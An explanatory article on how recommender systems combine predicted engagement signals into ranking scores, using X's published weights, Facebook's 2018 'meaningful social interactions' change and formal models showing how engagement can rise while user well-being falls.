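# How recommender systems trade user well-being for engagement, and how the trade can be limited

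## How a feed combines several interests into one ranking score

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Social networks and video and music services depend on these systems because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. Most recommender systems favour the items a user is most likely to act on. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes engagement as the main target of most recommenders. Engagement means an observable action on an item: a click, a like, a comment, a share, or time spent watching.

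Engagement and benefit often go together, since people tend to watch what they enjoy. But a reader may also click on a sensational headline and be disappointed by the article, as Jannach (2022) points out in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*. The company also wants revenue, creators want an audience, and advertisers want buyers. A feed can show items in only one order, so the system must combine all these interests into a single ranking score for each item. If a service trades its users' well-being for engagement, it does so largely in how it calculates that score.

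### From a request to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code for an outsider to trace a request through its "For You" feed. According to the code's documentation (X, 2026), when a user opens the app, the servers load the user's recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. The servers then gather candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder, a store of recent posts, returns those from followed accounts. Phoenix, a machine-learning model, searches posts from everyone else. One of its neural networks turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. Phoenix then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. De Pasquale and colleagues call this "two-tower" arrangement the standard design.

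*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, describes a pool of a few thousand posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A second Phoenix model then makes about sixty predictions of how the user would respond to each remaining post. Many are for welcome actions, such as a like, a reply or a follow, and others are for taps that signal annoyance ("not interested", mute, block and report). A few are amounts, such as seconds of viewing. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

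X adjusts the summed scores before setting the final order. It can lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, towards slots 15 and 16. When an author has several posts in the pool, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later ones never keep less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The last adjustment spreads similar posts apart, with some loss in score. X then takes the top 50, runs visibility checks that may remove some of them, and shows 35.

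### The sum itself

For a user *u* and an item *i*, the general formula is:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₖ · pₖ(u, i)

Each p is a prediction about one action, and each w is the weight on that action. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, describe this kind of weighted sum as typical, and they quote the version in documents that leaked from TikTok in 2021:

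score = P(like) · w_like + P(comment) · w_comment + E[playtime] · w_playtime + P(play) · w_play

P stands for a probability and E for an expected amount, so E[playtime] is the time the model expects the user to spend on the video. All four terms predict engagement. A user who watches to the end in irritation adds as much playtime as one who watches with pleasure. A full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and special cases, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

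Machine learning produces the predictions, but employees usually choose the weights, based on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement, according to Milli and colleagues. In an A/B test, a platform shows a changed feed to one random group of users and the old feed to another, then compares how the two groups behave. Whoever sets the weights decides how much of one objective to give up for another.

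Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that in August 2026 X put a weight of 0.5 on a like, 5 on a reply and −43.2 on "not interested". In an invented example with two posts and only these three actions, the model predicts that post A has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of "not interested", which gives 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. For post B the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.2%, which gives 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.086, or about 0.084. Post B ranks first because its higher chance of a reply outweighs both its lower chance of a like and its doubled chance of "not interested".

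In X's ranking score, each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. When X published the weights, some people saw −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with a small weight it would hardly affect the score.

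### X's current weights

Twitter first released part of its ranking code in 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called that release highly redacted and incomplete. X published a new system in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The release of 13 August included the weights in use. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, put the published codebase at 10 to 15 times its former size.

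X has kept changing the weights since. Mick, a user who reads every release, listed the weights in early December in a thread titled *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The table compares some of the August weights with those in Mick's list.

| Predicted action | 13 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
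| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for "not interested" fell relative to the weight on a like between August and December. A "not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes of equal probability in August and 79 in December. Mick presents the new figure as a heavier penalty, which is correct in absolute terms, but the weight on a like rose faster.

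X has also introduced labels for posts written to attract replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, the system does not count predicted replies when it ranks a post with the reply label. One of the switches for this rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in use.

The missing switch is part of a wider problem, which is that publishing code does not prove that X runs it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July Musk promised to open the whole codebase and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system. Even if the two matched perfectly, the code's effects would still be unknown. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* gives the example of paying subscribers, whose tweets' scores Twitter at one time multiplied by two to four. Their reach may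 have grown by more or less than that, and only Twitter could find out, by running an A/B test.

### Whose interests enter

A stakeholder is a party whose interests the ranking affects. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) starts with three: the users who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the platform. It also proposes a test, under which a system serves users alone only if it scores item *i* at least as high as item *j* whenever a user prefers *i* to *j*. A system that serves several parties can break this rule, for instance to give some providers fairer exposure, and its score then no longer predicts what the user would like best. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) adds less directly involved parties, such as the songwriter behind a recommended track, the concert venue where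 the artist might play, and government agencies.

The score represents users' interests through predictions of what they will do. Some platforms also include predictions of how a user would answer a survey question about the item, such as whether it was worth their time.

Ranking scores account for creators' interests through terms that adjust how often their work is shown, such as the boost X gives to little-known authors. In Jannach's commercial examples, a job site may have to guarantee each paid advertisement a minimum number of relevant views, and a hotel site may need to show every property often enough to keep its owner from leaving. Creators also change what they make to suit the weights in the score.

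Advertisers' interests enter the score through bids. According to Abdollahpouri and colleagues, placement in search advertising depends on both the bid and the likelihood of a click. The simplest version multiplies the two, which gives the revenue the platform can expect from showing the advertisement once. X inserts advertisements after ranking the posts, but advertisers still influence the order of the unpaid ones. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the default code can move posts so that advertisements appear only beside compatible content.

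The platform wants revenue and users who keep coming back. Neither needs its own term in the score, because staff can pick the weights that do best on both in tests. Sometimes commercial interests affect recommendations more directly. Spotify states on its page about recommendations that the cost of content, or whether the company can monetise it, may influence what it recommends. Burke and colleagues, who quote the page, call such openness rare in the industry.

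The interests of society at large affect the feed through law and through quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer. X's code has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. Most of the platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe give substantial weight to quality, for instance by lowering the scores of spam or clickbait.

Well-being has less influence than any of these interests. For an imaginary music service, Burke and colleagues list it among the listener's goals, alongside enjoyment and personal development. The measures they suggest for the listener are ratings, reviews, music knowledge and sharing, none of which would detect a change in mood. These measures are only a sample, but they show how easily designers can name a goal and then fail to measure it.

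### What "benefit to the user" can mean

Stated preference is what a user says, on reflection, that they want to see. In a 2022 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers showed people tweets from their own timelines and asked whether they wanted to see tweets of each type. The answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. The formal models use a similar concept, user utility, and Milli and colleagues define an item's value as how the user would value it upon reflection. Personal values are also related to stated preference. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 715 X users about their values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The comparison shows what people care about, but little about how the feed makes them feel.

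Satisfaction is a user's own rating of an item, a session or the service. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments, and kept some users on the old ranking for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues report that the change raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%.

Well-being means a user's mood, mental health and satisfaction with life. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about this, comparing users under the new ranking with a group who had gone without it for six months, and found no difference. The same change looks like a small success on the other measure, and both findings can be right.

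### Four levels of "maximising"

People often say that platforms maximise engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a statement can refer to four different levels of objective.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the whole company, or a team, works towards | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to content that breaks the rules |
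| Holdout goal | What a team must achieve over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users, views or quality, against a holdout |
| Launch test | Whether to release one change, after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking score | Which item comes first for one user | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A holdout is a group of users whom the platform keeps on an old or reduced version of the system after updating it for everyone else, to measure long-run effects. It works like an A/B test that runs indefinitely. Both methods usually record only what happens to the people who view the feed. If a new ranking changes what creators post, users in both groups see the changed posts, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal that effect.

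A company can consider well-being at one level and not at another. In 2018, Facebook staff surveyed well-being in the holdout, but the ranking itself was based on predicted interactions. Measuring well-being in a holdout is also much weaker than making it a goal, because no team is accountable for the result. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single items, so users' stated preferences can also carry weight in the ranking score of a company whose own goals are daily users and revenue. A survey term in that position is safe only as long as it does not reduce the company's number of users.

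A ranking change can move short-term and long-term engagement in opposite directions. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Their views were up by about 0.4% after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases, a two-week launch test judged only on watch time or views would have led to the wrong decision.

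A launch test is close to useless for detecting effects on well-being, which has to be measured by survey, while clicks are recorded automatically by the million. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even after one to six months. By the usual statistical formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 completed surveys in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01.

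## Weights as exchange rates between engagement and well-being

The weights in a ranking score act as exchange rates because they determine how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another. In X's August code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, and a like had a weight of 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calculates that 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a post's score as a certain like. If one of the terms measures well-being, the same calculation gives the amount of predicted engagement that offsets a given loss of well-being in the score.

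### The price of well-being in a weighted sum

Suppose a platform predicts two things about each post: how much engagement it will get from a user, and how it will affect that user's well-being, with a negative number for harm. The score is:

score = engagement + λ · well-being

Each post's ranking score is its engagement plus λ (lambda) times its well-being. Post A has engagement of 0.9 and well-being of −0.5. Post B has engagement of 0.5 and well-being of +0.2. A leads by 0.4 on engagement and B leads by 0.7 on well-being, so B ranks first only if 0.7λ is greater than 0.4, or λ is greater than about 0.571.

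Now suppose engineers replace the engagement model with one whose predictions are twice as high. A's lead on engagement becomes 0.8, and the threshold for λ doubles to 1.143.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | A, engagement doubled | B, engagement doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.30 |

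With λ still at 1, the new model ranks A above B, although nobody has decided that well-being matters less. Changing units or adding an engagement term could have the same effect. Staff who want to keep the old exchange rate must recalculate λ whenever the scale of another term changes.

Twitter published its engagement formula in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute called a first for a major platform. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about the formula, quotes the company's documentation as saying that Twitter originally set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them "to optimize for platform metrics". Rare actions therefore began with large weights. In the page's example, a 1% chance of a reply that the author then responds to adds 0.75 to the score, while a 20% chance of a like adds only 0.10. Equalizing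 average contributions is a convenient way to set initial weights, but it doesn't account for how much good or harm each action reflects.

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in engagement can make up for any loss of well-being. At λ = 1, a post with well-being of −5 ranks above B if its engagement exceeds 5.7. The loss is limited only if engagement has a maximum. If engagement can't go above 1 and λ is 10, the largest possible gain in engagement makes up for a well-being loss of only 0.1. But tiny differences in predicted well-being would then decide most of the ranking, which few platforms would accept.

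An objective that is missing from the score has a weight of zero, so any gain in engagement, however small, outweighs any loss in that objective. This is true even if the platform measures it. X's model, for example, predicts whether a user will pause on a post at all, but the August code multiplied that prediction by 0.0. A missing objective can still do well if it rises and falls with engagement. Platforms can't count on that for content quality, at least. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found negative correlations between quality and engagement, which they described as large.

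A weighted sum can also exclude a compromise between two posts, whatever the value of λ. Suppose a post C has engagement of 0.68 and well-being of −0.2, making it less engaging than A but also less harmful. C beats A only if λ is above 0.733 and beats B only if λ is below 0.45, so it never ranks first. Yet C is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Zheng and Wang (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommendations*, make the general point that a weighted sum cannot reach every Pareto-optimal solution. A platform that maximised engagement among posts with well-being of at least −0.3 would choose C.

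### Why noise lowers the weight on better signals

Even a platform that cares only about its users can be right to give a survey-based prediction of well-being a small weight, because the prediction may be too noisy. A low weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company cares more about engagement.

Milli and colleagues show this in a model with one user and two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. The platform predicts how likely the user is to respond to each item in several ways, such as clicking or liking. Each prediction equals the item's true value, plus a bias specific to that behaviour and item, plus random error. Two properties of a behaviour then determine its best weight:

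- **Value-faithfulness** is the average gap between the prediction for the better item and the prediction for the worse one. A like is more faithful than a click, because people click on good and bad items alike.
- **Variance** measures how much the prediction would scatter if the platform trained its model on different samples of data. It is often high for behaviours with few past examples.

The user's utility is the probability that the better item ranks first. The theorem gives the weights that maximise it:

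weight on behaviour j ∝ value-faithfulness of j / variance of j

The proof rests on the gap between the two items' scores. Write Fⱼ for faithfulness, Vⱼ for variance and wⱼ for the weight. The gap has an average of Σ wⱼFⱼ and a variance of 2 Σ wⱼ²Vⱼ, with the 2 there because both items' predictions contain errors. The better item ranks first with probability

Φ( Σ wⱼFⱼ / √(2 Σ wⱼ²Vⱼ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling a weight doubles what that behaviour adds to the average gap but quadruples what it adds to the variance. A noisy behaviour therefore reaches the point where more weight does harm sooner than a precise one does.

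If a click-like signal has a faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, the formula gives it a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A survey-based signal with a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 2 gets a weight of 1 / 2 = 0.5. The click gets ten times the survey's weight, although the survey tracks value twice as well.

| Weights | Click : survey | Chance that the better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0 : 1 | 69% |
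| Proportional to faithfulness | 1 : 2 | 73% |
| Click only | 1 : 0 | 87% |
| User-optimal | 10 : 1 | 89% |

A team that gave the survey double weight because it is twice as faithful would serve the user worse than a team that ignored the survey. If more data cut the survey signal's variance from 2 to 0.2, the two signals should get equal weight, and the better item would rank first 97% of the time. Platforms seem to be far from that. One told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers.

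The theorem assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent across behaviours, and that every behaviour is at least somewhat faithful. Creators may try to manipulate the signals, but in this model their efforts cancel out and the user-optimal weights stay the same.

With only two items, the model also leaves out much of the variety of a real feed. When Milli and colleagues simulated many items, the formula came close to the best weights if all the valued items attracted similar responses, but was clearly off if some drew far more clicks or recommendations than others. A click may be a good sign for most posts and a bad one for sensational headlines, yet a single weight has to cover both. Averaging over more data does not remove this error. The model also treats every wrong ordering as equally bad, whether the worse item is slightly dull or seriously upsetting. The theorem is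 therefore a good reason to put a small weight on a noisy survey, but a weaker one where a few items cause most of the harm.

### The test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on about 70 million links that people had shared publicly on Facebook. For each link, Facebook had released counts of views and reactions, with random noise added to protect privacy. The test used links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, and it covered six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry.

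Nobody had asked users which links they valued, so the researchers assumed that a "love" reaction showed one unit of value and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". To estimate variance, they recalculated each link's reaction rates on repeated random samples. They then ranked each month's links with three sets of weights: the user-optimal set, estimated from the previous month; a set based on faithfulness alone; and Facebook's own weights at the time, which gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like.

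The user-optimal weights produced more total value than either alternative. They did better than the faithfulness-only weights even though value in this test was the number of reactions multiplied by their faithfulness. Their top links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from sources that experts rated more highly.

The results on misinformation and source quality are more persuasive than the result on value, because neither measure was used to set the weights. The result on value depends on treating "love" as the standard, and a link can attract "love" without benefiting its readers. The exercise also re-ranked old data, so no user saw the new order, and it did not measure well-being.

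Accounting for variance doesn't always shift weight from rare signals to common ones. The faithfulness-only weights favoured "love" and "like", while the user-optimal weights, which also account for variance, favoured "love" and "wow", even though a "wow" is far rarer than a "like". A platform therefore has to measure both faithfulness and variance before it can tell which signals to favour.

### How platforms choose weights

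Staff who choose weights from tests, surveys and judgement can try only a few of the possible combinations, and ten weights with five possible values each have nearly ten million. Many platforms would like to find the weights that keep the most users coming back in the long run, but according to Cunningham and colleagues there is no agreed method. Finding these weights by experiment takes many large, long experiments. Records of past user behaviour give more precise estimates, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that the analysis can't fully adjust for.

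The workshop's participants shared a rough rule that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to predict retention better than quick ones. The rule is less reliable for judging whether users benefited, because an angry comment also takes effort.

A platform can also have software learn the weights. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, describe such a method, developed at the Indian social media company ShareChat. It works in four steps:

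1. The company picks one top metric, called the North Star, such as long-term retention, growth or revenue.
2. It serves feeds with randomly varied weights and records the North Star result each time.
3. It estimates how an untried set of weights would have done by counting the recorded results more heavily when their weights were close to the new set.
4. It picks the weights with the best pessimistic estimate, which is the estimated result minus a penalty for uncertainty.

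The penalty matters because the highest estimate among many candidates is often high by chance. The penalty is hard to calculate when few recorded results resemble the candidate. Jeunen and colleagues propose a correction that, in simulations, cut the data needed for reliable error margins by a factor of up to 60. They also tested the learned weights on two platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users, and report that the weights beat existing alternatives on several key metrics.

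Automatic tuning replaces dozens of judgements about weights with one judgement about the North Star metric. If that metric is retention, the software will raise the weight on a well-being term only as long as doing so brings users back. Where the two conflict, it will sacrifice well-being for retention without anyone having to approve the exchange rate. Better statistics make the system follow the chosen metric more closely, whatever that metric is. Engineers can set a minimum for a second metric and have the system retune its weights to stay above it, but someone must choose that minimum too.

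In theory, software could calculate all the Pareto-optimal systems and let people choose one after seeing the trade-offs each makes. *MORL-A2C* (2026), a study of healthy-food recommendations, describes such methods as typically too demanding for large catalogues. It instead uses a single reward with fixed weights, which it calls the main practical alternative.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

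Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is the best-documented case of weights going wrong. That January, Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. He warned that publishers and businesses would lose reach. He described the change to CNN in terms of exchange rates, saying that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing" time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions.

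Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to improve users' well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the service. Leaked documents show a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

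Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal notes, obtained by CNN, that show Facebook worked out the weights in little more than a month. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, meaning one with at least five or so different words, earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, which was 0.3 for strangers, so a five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points.

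In setting these weights, Facebook drew on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to see how much more their authors went on to post. But according to an internal document quoted by Milli and colleagues, the base weights came from experiments measuring value to the person who had posted, and Facebook used them to decide what other people would read. An author may be glad of a long comment thread that annoys most of its readers, and the score had no term for value to readers. The weights did not always reflect authors' views either. Many of those surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text got the same weight as a significant comment.

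Facebook's 2018 point system still gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, so a post likely to make a user angry got the same credit as one the user was likely to love. Milli and colleagues cite internal evidence that weighting angry reactions so heavily had made false, toxic and low-quality posts more common.

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments and generally raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note quoted by Metz lists time in the News Feed among the metrics that rose. The evidence on satisfaction is also mixed. Top ratings rose slightly in the holdout comparison, but in repeated surveys that summer many users said their feeds had become worse.

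Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material had amplified angry voices, and publishers and political parties told the company that they were posting more divisive material as a result. A spokesman replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is a fair point, but the staff had made a narrower claim about which posts the feed promoted.

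Facebook adjusted the weights much faster when they threatened growth. In April 2018 it found that the new metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a mix with more video. By contrast, the angry reaction still had the same weight as the other emojis in December 2019. Facebook later cut that weight to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced internally that it would drop it to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and according to a planning document, they asked the communications department whether one figure was "more externally defendable".

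Facebook's treatment of reshares was harder to change. The ranking score included a term called "downstream MSI" (for "meaningful social interactions"), which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post largely because of how other people were expected to respond to it. Facebook reduced this term for political and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so limited the spread of false content.

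Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Under that rule, Facebook would launch a change that reduced false or divisive content only if engagement barely fell. In 2021 Facebook went further for political content alone, removing all the weight its score gave to predicted comments and shares on those posts.

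## Why engagement can rise while users are worse off

Facebook's staff knew that some changes would help readers but reduce engagement. A platform can also make its users worse off without anyone at the company noticing. Several formal models show how engagement can rise while user utility, the benefit a user would endorse on reflection, falls. In the best-known model, the platform's only aim is to benefit its users, and it maximises engagement because it cannot observe that benefit directly.

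### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest has nearly emptied the bowl, the host can't tell from that whether the guest wants it refilled or hopes the host will take it away.

Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next item. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes into account that it may lose control later. Four numbers describe the situation:

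- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

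A session begins with a stretch in which the reflective self is interested. This lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each one brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the user would rather leave, but stays for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, which bring no benefit and cost W each. The totals are:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), or 0 if that is negative

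expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility cannot fall below zero because a user who expects a visit to make them worse off stays away, which also makes the session length zero. The table shows the effect of raising p when v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p | Items the user wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
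| 0.6 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 0.714 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Above 0.714 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily harder to stop, sessions would grow by half and then stop altogether when the user quit "cold turkey". As long as the user keeps coming back, a higher p means a longer session, so the platform has a reason to raise p until the user is about to quit. If p is all the platform can change, the content that maximises engagement therefore always leaves the user with zero utility.

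Real users would not all quit at the same point, because they have different alternatives. With the same content, someone whose time elsewhere is worth 1.2 per item quits when p passes 0.556, while someone whose time elsewhere is worth 0.5 stays until 0.909. The people with the best alternatives leave first, and those who remain have longer sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of active users alongside session length, since a test that measures only the sessions of people who still visit would not show that others had left.

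### What session length cannot show

Suppose an A/B test raises the average session from five items to six. If the new content holds the user's interest for longer (q rises from 0.8 to 0.833), utility rises from 2.5 to 3. If the content is instead harder to stop consuming (p rises from 0 to 0.5), utility falls to 1.5. The platform records an average of six items in both cases.

Asking users after each session how much they got out of it would help, but comparing the answers from long and short sessions can mislead. When p is 0.5 in the example, a ten-item session gives the user about 2.6 units of utility on average, and a two-item session only 0.4, because long sessions tend to be the ones in which the user's interest lasted. A team could conclude that longer sessions are good for users, even though the change that lengthened them had cut average utility by 1. It is better to compare different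 versions of the feed, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, and check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise the survey results.

Content that is hard to stop using can still be good for users, because people often get more out of content that holds their attention. Suppose each item's value rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p.

| p | v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
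| 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 | 2.05 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 0.873 | 2.373 | 11.9 | 0 |

Engagement and utility rise together until p reaches about 0.55, so up to that point a platform that maximised engagement would serve its users well. Beyond it, utility falls while engagement keeps rising, so session lengths alone don't reveal the turning point. When p reaches 0.8, sessions are 80% longer than at the start, but the user is no better off.

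Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most useful content, it must either be harder to stop consuming or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second when one short video would have been enough. Suppose the value per item, v, falls from 1.5 to 1.2, while the chance that the user stays interested after each item, q, rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The session doubles from five items to ten, but utility drops from 2.5 to 2. This happens even when p is zero, meaning the user has no trouble stopping.

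They also prove that users lose little when a service maximises engagement, provided no content is very hard to stop and all of it has roughly the same value. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best possible feed would hold users for five items, then the loss is at most about 0.58. A service devoted to one kind of material might meet these conditions, but one that mixes science lectures with celebrity gossip probably doesn't.

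Design matters as well as content. Autoplay raises p by giving the reflective self fewer chances to step in. A menu of suggested videos makes the user choose, but each thumbnail adds a temptation. If each has a 10% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, a menu of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one that does. A platform that sets menu length by testing engagement will therefore tend to offer too many options, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where it offers too few.

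### A feed that never learns what users would love

Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar showed in 2024 that engagement and utility can diverge even if users don't act on impulse. In their model, a user on each visit takes the best of a few recommended items or does something else. Most users prefer popular items, but a minority prefer niche ones. The system can identify the minority only by offering niche items and recording who takes them. A system that maximises engagement will tend not to offer them, because each one takes a slot from a popular item that most users would prefer.

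Compared with this system, one that begins by showing each user a mix of popular and niche items had 0.12% less engagement and 53.4% higher utility. The calculation used a discount factor of 0.99, which means that the platform values each visit 1% less than the one before.

A simpler invented example shows what causes such numbers. A service recommends two items per visit, and one user in five is a fan of niche items. A popular item is worth 1 to anyone, while a niche item is worth 4 to a fan and nothing to others. Every user takes an item on 90% of visits when both are popular. When the service offers one of each, fans still take something on 90% of visits, but other users do so on only 85%. The service can identify the fans after one mixed visit. It offers them niche items from then on, and they take one on 90% of visits.

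| Assumption changed | Engagement lost | Utility gained |
|---|---|---|
| None (discount factor 0.99) | 0.04% | 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Niche items worth 1.5 to fans | 0.04% | 10% |
| One user in twenty is a fan | 0.05% | 15% |
| Only one item per visit | 0.8% | 59% |

The loss of engagement is small because the service experiments only once, so the loss is averaged over many later visits. A second slot also helps, since users who don't care for the niche item can take the popular one. The gain in utility depends almost entirely on how many fans there are and how much more they value niche items, and the service can't infer either from engagement data. The 53.4% figure is therefore good evidence that maximising engagement can cause a large loss of utility, but it is a poor guide to the size of that loss on any real service.

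The example also assumes that fans take popular items as often as niche ones. If they took popular items on only 80% of visits, finding the fans would raise engagement too, and within a few visits the gain would make up for the engagement lost during the experiment. A platform that values long-term engagement would then explore out of self-interest. The conflict is serious only where people will accept items they like much less.

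### What it costs users to steer a feed

Users can push back against a recommender system by ignoring recommendations they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In Shirali's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides for how long. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but keeps listening when a distracting song by a favorite singer comes on.

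Suppose the tempting item is worth 8 to the user and holds them for ten minutes, while a better item is worth 10 and holds them for four. A system that maximises engagement will favour the tempting item unless the user turns it down more than 60% of the time. If most other users really prefer the tempting item, the system will also open the session with it, whatever this user does. The user's best strategy is then either to refuse the tempting item outright or to accept it every time.

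Refusing earns nothing on the first recommendation and 10 on each one after that. Accepting earns 8 every time. After five recommendations both strategies have earned 40, and from then on refusing is ahead. In general, with r for the value of an item to the user, the break-even point is

critical horizon = r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting))

A user who plans over a shorter horizon than this will give in every time, and the system will keep recommending what suits its own objective. The user needs a horizon of ten recommendations if the tempting item is worth 9, and two if it is worth 5. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. Each poor recommendation then harms the user little, but the losses add up over a long session.

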